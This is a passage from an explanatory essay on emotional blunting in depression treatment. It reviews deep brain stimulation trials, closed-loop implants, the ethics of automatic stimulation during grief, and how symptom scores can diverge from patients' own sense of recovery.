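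The evidence that stimulation keeps people well once they have recovered is better. *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Crowell, Garlow and colleagues, 2015) reports that when a device fails, depression usually gradually returns within weeks, even after years of remission, and lifts again some weeks after a repair. In a small controlled experiment by Puigdemont's group, four of five patients in remission stayed well during three months of real stimulation, compared with two during sham stimulation. The Scientist's *Deep Brain Stimulation Improves Depression Symptoms* reports that most of the 28 patients Mayberg's team followed for up to eight years responded and stayed better. It also notes that Mayberg shares in a patent on the therapy.

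A second large trial of subcallosal cingulate stimulation, TRANSCEND, is under way in the United States. According to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*, it began in September 2024 and was still recruiting towards a total of 100 patients in June 2026. Half will receive real stimulation and half sham for a year, after which everyone will receive real stimulation. The trial record on Syfrah (2024) gives April 2027 as the expected date for the last main measurements and lists the change in total MADRS score first among the main outcomes. If the investigators also reported the item on inability to feel, the trial could help show whether stimulation blunts feeling or restores it.

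Abbott, which makes the stimulator, is paying for the trial. The 2025 commentary's three authors all have financial ties to Abbott, and Mayberg licenses intellectual property to the company. These financial interests make a trial with a proper sham group especially welcome.

### The rough patch

Crowell's team described 30 patients who had received implants at Emory University over eight years. The team had considered 2,080 candidates and came to favour people whose faces and voices showed little emotion, who moved and spoke slowly, and who hardly reacted to events. After a year of stimulation, 17 of the 30 had responded on the HDRS-17 and 11 were in remission. The team saw patients every week for the first eight months and noticed that recovery tended to follow the same course.

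| Time since stimulation began | What patients and relatives notice | Depression score |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Relatives see livelier speech, movement and expression. The patient does more and has more emotions, including brief good moods, but reports no lasting lift | Usually falling |
| From weeks 10–12, for about four weeks | Anger, irritability, mood swings and strong reactions to setbacks | Often rising |
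| After six months | Steadier mood, longer-term plans and more tolerance of setbacks | Falling again |

The trial allowed no change in medication for the first six months, so the patients' range of feeling seems to have widened while they were still taking their usual drugs. This suggests that the illness had caused much of their flatness, although the drugs may have limited how much feeling came back.

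Crowell and colleagues call the second stage a "rough patch" and interpret it as emotional range returning before the patient has learned to handle it. Suppose a man has felt almost nothing about his marriage for years. In the third month of stimulation he starts going out again, quarrels with his wife, and weeps about it in front of the clinician who rates his depression. His tears raise his HDRS-17 score, and worse sleep or anxiety may raise it further. He looks more depressed than he did a month earlier, but he is reacting normally to a quarrel. Crowell's patients generally did not meet the criteria for a major depressive episode during this stage, even when their scores rose. They had to learn to tell normal sadness from depression and to trust that the sadness would pass.

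Khairuddin and colleagues mention that other teams also saw a temporary worsening. It came at about 16 weeks in work by Holtzheimer and Mayberg, who attributed it to the difficulty of returning to social life, and at four months in Lozano's trial. This fits Crowell's account fairly well, because a person who leaves the house more often has more to be upset about.

But some of the worsening may be real depression. At a similar stage, Puigdemont's group reported that depression returned in some patients and that one attempted suicide. Crowell's article is also a record of clinical impressions, with no count of how many of the 30 went through a rough patch and no separate measurements of emotional range. Without a sham group, we can't rule out that early hopes improved the scores and then faded. Fading hope would explain why patients got worse at around three months, but not so easily why they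 then improved.

The Emory team did not adjust the stimulation during this period, and the mood swings settled. But the team also started psychotherapy in earnest, so it is unclear whether patients would have done as well without it.

Recovery is slow, which suggests that stimulation gradually changes the brain's wiring. *Deep brain stimulation induces white matter remodeling* (2026) reports that stimulating this region increased myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, in a tract that runs through it. The experiment was apparently done in animals, and it can't show whether rewiring causes the mood swings.

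### When a rising score triggers an adjustment

Many trials have doctors change the settings if a patient's score gets worse. Crowell's team warns that this could interrupt recovery during the rough patch. Suppose a patient's score rises in week 11, so the doctor raises the voltage. If the patient was in fact recovering, the new setting disturbs that recovery and may have effects of its own. In the Australian trial, patients blamed particular settings for anxiety, irritability and mania. Such effects would raise the score further and lead to another change.

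The doctor could also mistakenly credit the higher voltage for the patient's recovery and use it sooner on the next patient. The rough patches Crowell described usually passed in about four weeks, so a patient whose doctor raised the voltage in the second week would often have felt better two weeks later anyway.

The team suggests that this may have contributed to the failure of the controlled trials, partly because investigators may have measured the outcome during the rough patch. That could be true of trials with their main measurement at around four months. It is a weaker explanation for BROADEN, which compared the groups over six months, because a rough patch that began in week 12 and lasted four weeks would have ended two months before the comparison did. But Crowell also writes that emotional oversensitivity usually fades after six months, which is not entirely consistent with that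 timing. Repeated adjustments could also have prolonged the disruption.

Nobody has tested whether adjusting the voltage while scores are worsening does harm. The trial by Alagapan and colleagues suggests that some adjustment is compatible with recovery. Its psychiatrists could raise the voltage each week, based partly on the change in the patient's HDRS-17 score and partly on their own judgement, and nine of the ten patients responded. Leaving the voltage unchanged can also be dangerous. One patient relapsed after doing well at first, and improved steadily only after three voltage increases. A doctor who attributed that relapse to returning emotion, and so didn't raise the voltage, would have left a seriously ill person without help.

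### A brain signal trained on the scale

Alagapan's team hoped that brain recordings could help doctors tell a temporary difficult period from a relapse. The ten patients had stimulators that could also record electrical activity in the subcallosal cingulate. The patients' average HDRS-17 score fell from 22.3 before surgery to 7.3 after 24 weeks of stimulation, and seven reached remission.

The study had no control group, and some of the improvement came before continuous stimulation began. In the five patients whose recordings the team later used to develop the signal, the average score fell by 4.4 points after surgery and brief test stimulation, about a quarter of their total improvement.

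The team had usable recordings from six patients, five who had recovered in the typical way and the one who relapsed. For the five, the researchers used weekly HDRS-17 scores to label the first four weeks of stimulation "sick" and the last four "stable response". They trained a neural network to distinguish the two periods using the recordings, each time leaving out one patient and testing the network on that person. Given a random sick week and a random well week, the network would give the sick week the higher "sick" rating about 87% of the time. The researchers then reduced the differences the network relied on to a single number, which is high when the patient is sick and low when they are well.

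They also calculated this number for the weeks in between. More than 90% of the time, it agreed with the Hamilton scale on whether the patient had reached a stable response. It fell in the week after a voltage increase, while the Hamilton score did not change consistently. The number may therefore reflect the effect of an adjustment sooner than the scale does, but it may also respond to voltage whether or not the patient has improved.

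In the patient who relapsed, whose recordings had not been used in training, the signal crossed into the "sick" range in week 12, but the Hamilton score did not show the relapse until week 17. This patient was well first and sick later, and the signal moved in the same order, which is evidence that the network had not simply learned to recognize how long the stimulator had been on. It could have learned that from the training data, where every sick week came early and every well week came late.

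Still, this was one patient, and the team analysed the recordings afterwards. The signal matched the scale 75% of the time over the 24 weeks, and the five weeks of early warning probably account for most of the roughly six weeks when they differed. Those five weeks look like a warning in hindsight because a relapse followed. A doctor watching the signal in week 12 could not have known whether it was a false alarm, and six patients are too few to show how often false alarms occur.

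In another patient, the signal indicated stable recovery well before the Hamilton score did. The researchers found from the individual items that anxiety had kept the total up while the core symptoms of depression had not worsened, and the psychiatrist's notes supported this. In a case like this, a doctor might raise the voltage unnecessarily, and the signal could have helped to prevent that.

A signal trained on the Hamilton scale could be more accurate than the scale itself, because a network trained to find what all the patients share will tend to filter out errors that differ between them, such as a high score caused by a bad week at home or poor sleep. It can't correct an error that the scale makes in the same way for everyone. If numb patients score in the healthy range, the researchers will label their weeks "stable response", and the network will learn to classify whatever numbness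 looks like in the brain as recovery. A low reading would then falsely reassure the doctor, just as a low score would.

Nothing suggests that Alagapan's patients were numb. Their facial expressions in weekly interviews changed as they recovered, and the changes involved muscle movements that other researchers have linked to both sadness and happiness. But the team trained its face-reading software on the same "sick" and "stable response" periods, so the software's agreement with the brain signal is not an independent check on those labels. The researchers also collected MADRS scores every week, so they could use each patient's score for inability to feel in the final month to check whether everyone the network was trained to classify as well had also regained their feelings.

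## Implants that stimulate when they detect low mood

Alagapan's team looked for a signal that might help a doctor tell passing distress from a relapse, and the doctor would still have decided what to do. A closed-loop implant acts on the signal automatically. Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two designs in *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*. A responsive device gives a burst of fixed length each time it detects the signal, while an adaptive device keeps adjusting the stimulation as the signal changes. The device in the first depression case was responsive.

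### The first patient

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco. She had been severely depressed since childhood, and neither combinations of antidepressants nor ECT had helped.

Surgeons first placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain for ten days. The electrodes covered five regions on each side, including the amygdala and the ventral capsule and ventral striatum (VC/VS), which includes the nucleus accumbens. The team stimulated the regions in turn and asked her how she felt. According to UCSF's *Personalized Brain Stimulation Alleviates Severe Depression Symptoms* (2021), stimulating some sites reduced her anxiety, while stimulating others raised her energy or restored pleasure. Stimulating the right VC/VS gave the most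 consistent relief. At one pair of contacts, her symptoms improved in 11 of 13 trials.

The team also needed a signal to trigger the stimulation. Over the ten days, the woman rated her depression and anxiety 335 times. To make her mood vary, the researchers had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media. They sorted the ratings into severe and mild symptom states, then compared 35 recordings of her brain at rest. They could identify the correct state 77% of the time from gamma activity (fast electrical rhythms) in the amygdala alone.

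The match held up in new data, which made it less likely to be a chance result of choosing among up to 246 features of brain activity with so few recordings. In a second operation, surgeons implanted a stimulator that American regulators had already approved for epilepsy, with one lead in the right amygdala and another in the right VC/VS. For two and a half months, the device only recorded. In 16 new comparisons, gamma activity accounted for 79% of the variation in how depressed she said she was.

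On day 74 the team switched on the stimulation. Each time gamma activity crossed the threshold, the device stimulated the VC/VS for six seconds at 1 milliamp, which was too weak for her to notice. The researchers had also tried 2 milliamps, but she could feel it, and in some trials it helped her less.

| Measure | Before stimulation | After stimulation began |
|---|---|---|
| MADRS | 33 | 14 after 12 days, below 10 several months later |
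| Six Hamilton items, last rating before and next morning | 12 | 1 |
| Six Hamilton items, weekly average | 16 (2 ratings) | 1.6 (30 ratings) |
| Self-rated depression, weekly average | 77 (3 ratings) | 10 (31 ratings) |

Two or three ratings are a weak baseline, and a patient who has had two brain operations has good reason to hope the device will work, which could itself improve her mood. Hope is less likely to explain a lasting remission, since Scangos and colleagues put the one-year remission rate under ordinary treatment at about 3.5% for patients like her. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study using personalised brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, the neuroscientist Jonathan Roiser pointed out that the study had no control condition, and his colleague Vladimir Litvak added that constant stimulation might have worked as well.

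Litvak's point matters because the device stimulated very often. The team capped it at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes, because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep. The count restarted at 7:00, and on 81% of days the device reached the cap, at 19:40 on average. On a typical day, it gave a burst about every two and a half minutes until then. Her daily dose was nearly the same on four days out of five, however she felt, and the signal mainly affected when in the day she received it.

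### Testing whether the timing matters

Her treatment was part of a trial called PReSiDio, which plans to include 12 patients. Each first spends ten days with temporary electrodes, as she did. The permanent implant follows, and the researchers take roughly 4 to 12 months to find that patient's own signal. The final stage, as ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)* describes it, is a blinded crossover, in which every patient goes through three conditions in random order for six weeks each:

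- stimulation triggered by the patient's own signal
- no stimulation
- stimulation triggered by a sham signal

After six months of treatment, the patient goes through all three again.

The sham signal provides the comparison that Litvak missed, or something close to it, since it delivers intermittent stimulation at times unrelated to the patient's symptoms. If patients do just as well on it, the months spent looking for a personal signal were unnecessary. The comparison with no stimulation is harder to interpret, because Crowell's patients took weeks to relapse when their devices failed. If these patients do too, six weeks without stimulation may look better than it should.

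No crossover results appear to be public yet. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, an undated set of slides by the trial team (Krystal, Chang and colleagues), lists six participants and concludes that stimulation can relieve depression immediately and that signals of mood can be found. It describes the evidence that the treatment works as preliminary. The slides also include a discouraging result from another team's sham-controlled trial of constant VC/VS stimulation, in which 20% of patients responded to real stimulation and 14% to sham. Krystal's team thinks that trial failed partly because it used the same site for everyone, which is plausible but untested.

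UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* admits only patients whose scores on the six Hamilton items vary by at least two points when they answer them three times a day for three days. Without that variation, the researchers would have nothing to match a signal to. Crowell's team favoured people who hardly reacted to events, some of whom would probably not qualify for this trial. Closed-loop stimulation may therefore have little to offer depressed people whose mood is constantly flat.

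### The funeral objection

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an objection he credits to Schönau and colleagues. They imagine a woman called Cora, whose implant records her brain activity and treats her depression automatically. If Cora goes to a funeral, her sadness is normal, but the implant has no information about where she is or why she is sad.

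Richter compares the implant to a sensor that calls an ambulance when an elderly person falls, but may also call one when visiting grandchildren jump around the room. Designers can add more measurements, but no limited list will cover every situation. Richter accepts a device that chooses the means to a goal the patient has set, but objects when it in effect chooses the goal, here by determining which of Cora's feelings need treatment.

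An SSRI and an ordinary stimulator also keep working during a funeral, but a closed-loop device differs in that it may stimulate more because Cora is grieving. Whether she would lose anything of value by grieving less is a separate question. The objection also holds only if the device's signal tracks ordinary sadness as well as illness, stimulation takes the feeling away, and Cora can't stop the device.

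### Whether the signal separates sadness from illness

Nothing in the San Francisco procedure would have taught the software to distinguish ordinary sadness from depression. The researchers defined the two states it was trained to detect by how bad the patient felt, and they used films and memories to change her mood. If a sad film made her ratings worse, the software learned from that as well as from her depression.

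In other closed-loop research, signals linked to symptoms also appeared at other times. In an experiment on post-traumatic stress disorder that Langbein and colleagues review, theta, a slower rhythm in the amygdala, increased both when patients' symptoms flared up and when they looked at unpleasant pictures. In two women with binge eating disorder, the trigger signal appeared just before they lost control of their eating, but it overlapped with signals from normal states such as sleep.

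The newest evidence comes from Shanghai, where doctors stimulated the nucleus accumbens and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis in 26 patients with depression. Half responded and 35% reached remission while everyone knew the device was on, according to HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025). The study also had a blinded phase, with two weeks of real stimulation and two of sham, but *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes in depression* leaves those results for another article. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, report that theta activity in the bed nucleus was related to patients' depression and followed their anxiety from moment to moment. Such a signal could be a useful trigger,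 but it could also set off stimulation when a patient is only nervous before an exam.

Some evidence points the other way. Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Highly Individualized Deep-Brain Stimulation Helps a Patient With Severe Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes a 2018 study in which a brain signal of anxiety appeared only in the 13 participants who were already relatively anxious. Everyone is anxious sometimes, so that signal may have reflected something closer to a disorder. Signals also differ widely between people. More gamma activity accompanied worse depression in the San Francisco patient's amygdala, but milder depression in the bed nucleus of a man whom Langbein and colleagues mention. One patient's device might therefore respond to grief while another's does not.

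Training a device to ignore grief would be difficult. Researchers would need recordings from patients who were bereaved but not depressed, and someone would have to decide which patients those were. Richter notes that psychiatrists themselves disagree about how to make that distinction. Earlier editions of the American diagnostic manual generally excluded recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of major depression, but DSM-5 dropped the exclusion.

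The team could more easily test whether a given patient's device reacts to sadness. Once she has recovered, they could turn off the stimulation for an hour, leave the detector running, and show her a sad film. If detections rose well above their usual rate, this part of the objection would be true of her.

### Whether stimulation takes the feeling away

In the San Francisco case, the device could register a detection when the patient was not sad. It kept reaching its daily cap on most days after her scores had fallen, so it must have detected hundreds of events on days when she felt well. It would have been stimulating her at a funeral anyway, and the question is how much more it would have stimulated her there than on an ordinary day.

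On days when the device reached the cap, it gave about 24 bursts an hour. If grief doubled that rate for two hours, she would receive some 47 extra bursts, which add up to a little under five minutes of stimulation. She would then reach the cap earlier and receive less stimulation later in the day. The device therefore seems unlikely to remove grief that the usual dose had left intact. The usual dose might already have weakened her grief, but that problem would come from the stimulation as a whole and would remain even if the bursts came at random.

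Nobody has reported whether she could still grieve. The six Hamilton items include apathy, and her total was close to zero, so she can't have been very apathetic. She also described stimulation at the chosen contacts as pleasurable and energizing, which doesn't sound like blunting. But the team reports only her total MADRS score, which was below 10 and could include the full 6 points for inability to feel.

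Stimulation at the wrong moment might also make someone feel worse. Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results from Michael Fox's team, in which electrodes connected to the brain's "depression circuit" relieved depression in people who were severely depressed but caused it in people who were not depressed. If this holds up, a device that misclassifies grief as illness could do more harm than slightly dulling the person's feelings. However, the finding apparently concerns electrode placement for continuous stimulation, and brief bursts may act differently.

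### Whether the patient can stop it

Richter cites Gilbert's observation that a patient with an epilepsy implant will not need to consent each time the device acts. Richter would like depressed patients to be "in the loop" and asked before each stimulation, but he concedes that asking several times a day is impractical. In San Francisco, the patient would have had to answer every two and a half minutes. The team had also chosen bursts that she couldn't feel, so that they wouldn't interrupt her life.

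A patient who isn't asked before each stimulation could still switch the device off for an afternoon if it had a control for this. Scangos and colleagues don't describe such a control for their patient, but other trials have one. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, one researcher says that patients can switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation whenever they like. The device would then stop reacting to their grief but would still stimulate them. Another researcher says that patients can turn the device on or off but can't change the strength of the stimulation.

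The San Francisco patient could probably have switched her device off safely for a few hours. On most days she received no stimulation between about 19:40 and 7:00 the next morning, and she stayed well. The weakest part of the objection is the claim that patients can't override the device, because designers can add an off button. The button would help less when grief comes without warning, since she would have to remember that the device was running.

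### What the researchers said

The 23 researchers in those interviews worked on adaptive stimulation for six disorders, including depression, OCD and Parkinson's disease. The interviews came out in 2020, before Scangos's team published its results, so the researchers' comments about depression were largely predictions.

Of the 23 researchers, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One expected that automatic adjustment would trouble psychiatric patients more than people with a tremor. This researcher said that a tremor is plainly a malfunction, but mood, anxiety and energy are "much more your core sense of being". Others were less worried, because the patients they knew understood how the device worked and trusted the people who set it. Thirty percent raised concerns about personality or identity, including mania in people with OCD and the possibility that a device meant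 to improve mood would also change personality.

Another researcher described the funeral problem in reverse. Suppose a device reduces stimulation when it detects hypomania, and the patient has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The device classifies her happiness as hypomania and turns the stimulation down, and her depression returns. This may be the more serious failure, because it interrupts treatment she needs, whereas at the funeral she gets a few more minutes of the stimulation she receives every day.

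Several interviewees asked what the device should treat as normal. For tremor, the target is no tremor, but nobody could say how much anxiety or worry is right. One interviewee doubted that a patient could consent once to a treatment that changes from moment to moment. Another suggested that the device alert patients before it adjusts itself, so that they could refuse.

These views come from people who build and test the devices, and they were mostly guessing how patients would feel. Patients' own accounts are scarcer. Richter quotes people with Parkinson's disease who said they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll" after ordinary DBS, so patients can feel controlled even without a closed loop. In a 2016 study by Klein that the interviewers cite, most patients with conventional stimulators preferred that their clinicians have the main control over the settings.

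### Limits, a pause button and regular reviews

The daily cap in San Francisco protected the patient's sleep, but it would do little to limit the device's response to grief at a funeral, because the device could deliver much of the day's permitted stimulation in a few hours. A limit on bursts per hour would restrict that response more directly. If the limit were close to her usual rate, grief could hardly increase the stimulation. But the limit would also keep the device from responding fully if her illness suddenly worsened, so it would make most sense if PReSiDio shows that the timing of stimulation matters little.

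If the limit on stimulation depends on the same program as the detector, a software fault may disable both. Fleeting and colleagues report a proposal to copy safeguards from the first defibrillator designed for bystanders. Separate hardware limited the energy of its shocks regardless of what the program did, and a separate channel checked the quality of the heart signal. An implant could likewise withhold stimulation when its recording is too poor to trust.

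Some interviewees hesitated to give patients control when the electrodes are in the reward system, as they were in San Francisco, because patients might overstimulate themselves. A button that can only pause the device avoids this, but a patient who has lost hope might turn off her treatment and leave it off. The device could restart after a day unless she and her doctor agree otherwise, and she could name a relative for the doctor to call if she keeps pausing it.

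Reviews are necessary partly because brain signals drift. Adaptive stimulation has been in clinical use for Parkinson's disease since 2025. Andrea Kühn's team found that the signal that triggers it could move outside its thresholds over several weeks, for unknown reasons, and that patients then received the wrong stimulation. Her eight patients needed an average of seven sessions to get the settings right. Scangos and colleagues say they have not yet studied drift in depression.

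At a review, the doctor can also ask the patient whether she still wants the device to work as it does. The doctor could compare the times of the bursts with her diary and ask about the hours when the device stimulated most. If those hours include her father's funeral or a quarrel with her son, and she would rather have had those feelings without stimulation, the doctor could raise the threshold or show her how to pause the device next time.

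## The cases compared: when a better score is not a better outcome

Patients treated with antidepressants or with each kind of brain stimulation usually reported less distress, at least for a while. The Copenhagen volunteers had little distress to begin with. The five cases differ more in what happened to pleasant feeling and to responsiveness, meaning how strongly a person's feelings or choices follow events.

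| Case | What researchers measured | What they changed | Unpleasant feeling | Pleasant feeling | Responsiveness | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on antidepressants | Depression scales, the ODQ, interviews | Drug and dose | Weaker | Weaker in many, stronger in some | Often lower, by patients' own accounts | Patients, often only as they recovered |
| Healthy volunteers on escitalopram | Choices, brain activity, questionnaires | Escitalopram or placebo for about 26 days | No reported change | No reported change, except more trouble reaching orgasm | Lower in two tasks, unchanged in a third | Researchers, through statistical analysis |
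| Nucleus accumbens (Tübingen) | Self-ratings from 1 to 10 | Voltage | Gone at 4 volts, back at 5 | Rose steeply | Not measured | The patient, at once |
| Subcallosal cingulate | HDRS-17, clinicians' impressions | Constant stimulation | Fell, rose for some weeks, fell again | Returned gradually | Higher | Relatives first, then patients |
| Closed-loop implant | Six Hamilton items, self-ratings, MADRS, amygdala activity | Six-second bursts triggered by a brain signal | Fell within a day | Bursts felt pleasurable in testing, later effect not reported | Not reported | The patient, in her daily ratings |

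The evidence on responsiveness is the weakest. Researchers measured it in the volunteers, who didn't report feeling any different, but rarely in patients outside the imipramine trial.

The person being treated is also not always the first to notice a change. In the volunteers, the lower sensitivity showed up only in statistical analysis. Langley and colleagues also gave them tests of emotion recognition and moral judgement, and bargaining and gambling games, none of which showed a reliable effect of escitalopram. In the subcallosal cingulate patients, relatives noticed the first changes. A doctor who relies on the patient's own rating may miss both a loss of feeling and its return.

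### A simple model of dulled feeling

A simple model can illustrate why the same dulling might help a person at one time and harm her at another, though nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let p be the total strength of a woman's response to the good events of a week, and n the total strength of her response to the bad ones. A single factor, g, scales both. It is 1 without dulling and 0.5 if a drug halves all feeling.

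Reported distress = g × n

Balance of feeling = g × (p − n)

While she is depressed, she enjoys little and many things hurt her, so let p be 10 and n be 40. After she recovers, let p be 40 and n be 20.

| | Distress, g = 1 | Distress, g = 0.5 | Balance, g = 1 | Balance, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (p = 10, n = 40) | 40 | 20 | −30 | −15 |
| Recovery (p = 40, n = 20) | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

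Distress halves in both rows, so a scale that counted only distress would show the same proportional improvement. But the balance rises by 15 points in depression and falls by 10 in recovery, because dulling everything equally helps when bad feeling outweighs good and does harm when the reverse is true.

This would explain why many of the Oxford interviewees were grateful for the flattening at first and resented it later. It fits less well with Goodwin's survey, where the more depressed patients judged their blunting more harshly.

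The model also applies to a recovered patient deciding whether to stop the drug. Her balance is 10 on the drug, 20 off it if she stays well, and −30 if the depression comes back. Suppose she would stay well if she kept taking the drug. If she stopped and then spent a share q of her time in relapse, her average balance would be 20 − 50q, which is more than 10 only if q is below one fifth. So a patient might be right to stay on a drug that halves her feelings if her risk of relapse is high.

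Taken literally, the model implies that as long as n is larger than p, every reduction in g improves the balance, so the best value is 0, at which she feels nothing. Few people would call that a successful treatment. The model goes wrong because it treats feelings as amounts that cancel out, and because it holds p and n fixed, when a treatment that works changes both.

### When good and bad feelings dull unequally

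A single g is also too simple if a drug affects good and bad feelings differently. Suppose it halves the recovered woman's unpleasant feelings. Her balance is the same as without the drug if her pleasant feelings weaken by a quarter (40 × 0.75 − 20 × 0.5 = 20), better if they weaken by less, and worse if they weaken by more. Whether an SSRI is a burden in recovery therefore depends on how much it weakens pleasant feelings relative to unpleasant ones, and nobody has measured that ratio.

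The experiments on learning don't settle which kind of feeling an SSRI dulls more. After about three and a half weeks of escitalopram, Langley and colleagues found slower learning from punishment and no change in learning from reward. But when Luo and colleagues reanalysed choices people had made a few hours after a single dose, they found a lower learning rate for reward (a difference of −0.20, 95% interval −0.36 to −0.04) and no change in the rate for punishment. How fast a person learns from an outcome may also have little to do with how strongly she feels about it.

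The imipramine trial fits the model least well, because the response to unpleasant activities weakened while the response to pleasant ones grew. A drug with that effect would improve the balance in both illness and recovery, and its users would have no reason to complain of blunting. The single-factor model therefore applies, at most, to patients whose pleasant and unpleasant feelings have both dulled, as most of the Oxford interviewees described.

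### Scores that rise as feeling returns

Running the model in reverse may explain the "rough patch" under subcallosal cingulate stimulation. If g goes from 0.5 back to 1 in a person with p = 40 and n = 20, her distress doubles from 10 to 20, but her balance also doubles. She is better off even though she cries more, loses her temper more often and gets a worse depression score.

The same rise in g would be bad for someone who is still ill. With p = 10 and n = 40, distress goes from 20 to 40 and the balance falls from −15 to −30. A doctor who sees only that distress has doubled can't tell which of the two patients she is seeing. For this reason, Crowell and colleagues want trial rules to allow for cases where the score doesn't match the clinician's impression.

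That gives the clinician a lot of discretion, and one who believes in the treatment may mistake a relapse for a rough patch. Asking about good moments as well as bad ones would be a better safeguard. If feeling is returning, both should become stronger, whereas in a relapse the good moments should fade. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* (2022) describes a study that could supply such data. Its researchers collect brain recordings and patients' self-ratings twice a day, along with video diaries. More laughter as well as more tears in the diaries around the third month would support Crowell's account much better than clinical impressions do.

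### What patients count as recovery

A better score can mislead for three reasons. The scale may omit something that matters, the treatment may change what a patient reports without changing the state the report was evidence of, or the total may hide items that moved in opposite directions. The model accounts for only the first, and assumes that the score measures distress correctly.

Researchers can find out what a scale omits by asking patients what they hope to get back. In *How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined?* (2006), Zimmerman, McGlinchey and colleagues interviewed patients in Rhode Island about how they would know their depression was in remission, and turned their answers into 16 statements. They then asked 535 outpatients in treatment for depression to rate the importance of each. The outpatients most often rated three things "very important": features of positive mental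 health such as optimism and self-confidence, a return to their usual self, and a return to their usual level of functioning. Absence of symptoms was rated so almost as often.

Patients want their symptoms gone, but they want other things too. On average they rated 10.7 of the 16 statements very important, and 15 of the 16 got that rating from more than half the patients. When they had to choose the single most important statement, absence of symptoms was one of four that more than 10% chose. Trials usually check only for symptoms, using a cutoff of 7 on the HDRS-17. The cutoff goes back to a 1988 consensus conference, where experts took full remission to mean no more than minimal symptoms.

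In *What is important in being cured from depression?*, the Belgian researchers Demyttenaere, Donneau and colleagues (2014) studied 426 outpatients who were starting an antidepressant. The patients and their doctors each rated 51 items from 1 to 5 by how much each mattered for being cured. The researchers classed seven of the patients' ten highest items as positive feeling, compared with four of the doctors'. After three months of treatment, nine of the patients' top ten were positive feelings. How much they enjoyed life ranked first, and feeling down, depressed or hopeless had dropped to tenth.

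Doctors and patients differed less than those counts suggest. At the start, they rated feeling down almost the same (4.09 from doctors, 4.07 from patients), but patients gave higher ratings to enjoyment of life (4.35, against 3.87 from doctors) and to finding life meaningful (4.35 against 3.73). Doctors also ranked "little interest or pleasure in doing things" third, but the researchers counted it as a symptom of depression rather than as positive feeling. They did count the ability to concentrate as positive feeling, which is doubtful.

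A more worrying result from the same study is that the doctors' ratings of how ill each patient was overall rose with depressive symptoms, anxiety and impairment, but had no significant relation to how little positive feeling the patient reported. Even a doctor who thinks enjoyment is important may therefore overlook its absence in a patient.

Demyttenaere and colleagues suggest that positive feeling climbed the list after three months because treatment relieves bad feelings more than it restores good ones, so patients notice more what is still missing. They add that the drugs may contribute, and cite a small number of studies in which patients who reached remission on drugs like fluoxetine reported less positive and less negative feeling than healthy people. But the survey didn't measure blunting, and people who no longer feel desperate may simply turn their attention to what comes next.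 About a quarter of the patients didn't answer the second time. Lundbeck, the maker of vortioxetine, provided logistical support and paid for the statistical analysis.

In one American study that Demyttenaere and colleagues cite, the PHQ symptom score was a fairly good guide to how far patients considered themselves recovered, accounting for 60% of the variation. Adding five questions, on happiness, contentedness, emotional control, gloom about the future and the ability to bounce back, improved it noticeably, accounting for another 11%.

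Depression scores and patients' own judgments can disagree in either direction. Some people score in the normal range on the Hamilton scale but don't consider themselves to be in remission. Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues (2012) tried to explain this mismatch in *Why Do Some Depressed Outpatients Who Are in Remission*. In the subcallosal cingulate trials, some patients who counted as non-responders said that their lives had improved meaningfully, and kept the device when the team offered to remove it.

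None of this shows that patients' criteria should replace the score. Patients who reach remission on symptom scales are less likely to relapse than those who only respond, which is a strong reason to keep measuring symptoms. The 2006 survey recommends testing rival definitions of remission by how well they predict later outcomes. If optimism or enjoyment predicted relapse better than a low Hamilton score did, doctors would have a medical reason to ask about them, besides the fact that patients want them.

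### When treatment changes only the report

The man in Tübingen shows a different problem, because his rating of 10 reflected the voltage and not his life. In the model, the current added a constant to his mood, regardless of p and n, rather than scaling his responses to events.

He very probably did feel wonderful, so his report was not false. Whether anything was wrong with the rating depends on what one wanted to learn from it. Depressed people often feel terrible when nothing in their lives explains it, and a treatment that removes the feeling and changes nothing else may have done its job. The rating misleads when a doctor takes it as a sign of something else, such as an easing of an OCD patient's compulsions. Denys's patient became happy without any easing of the compulsions.

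Closed-loop stimulation has a similar problem, because the device relies on a brain signal in place of the patient's report. Scangos and colleagues checked how stimulation affected this signal in five trials with temporary electrodes in one patient. Gamma activity in her amygdala fell in both trials in which her symptoms improved, and in none of the other three. This is reassuring, but five trials in one person can't rule out that stimulation could lower gamma activity without relieving her symptoms. If that happened, the device would detect fewer events and stop treating her while she was still ill, so her own ratings remain an important check.

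### A total that hides opposite changes

The clearest example of items moving in opposite directions is a trial whose total score made a drug look worse than it was. Lewis, Duffy and colleagues (2019) report on this trial, called PANDA, in *The clinical effectiveness of sertraline in primary care*. They randomly assigned 655 patients from 179 British family practices to the SSRI sertraline or a placebo for up to 12 weeks. All the patients had symptoms of depression, and both they and their doctors were unsure whether an antidepressant would help.

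The main outcome was the PHQ-9 total after six weeks, which averaged 7.98 on sertraline and 8.76 on placebo. After adjustment, scores on sertraline were 5% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 7% higher, so the trial found no clear effect on this score. Yet patients on sertraline were less anxious, had better mental-health-related quality of life, and more often said they felt better.

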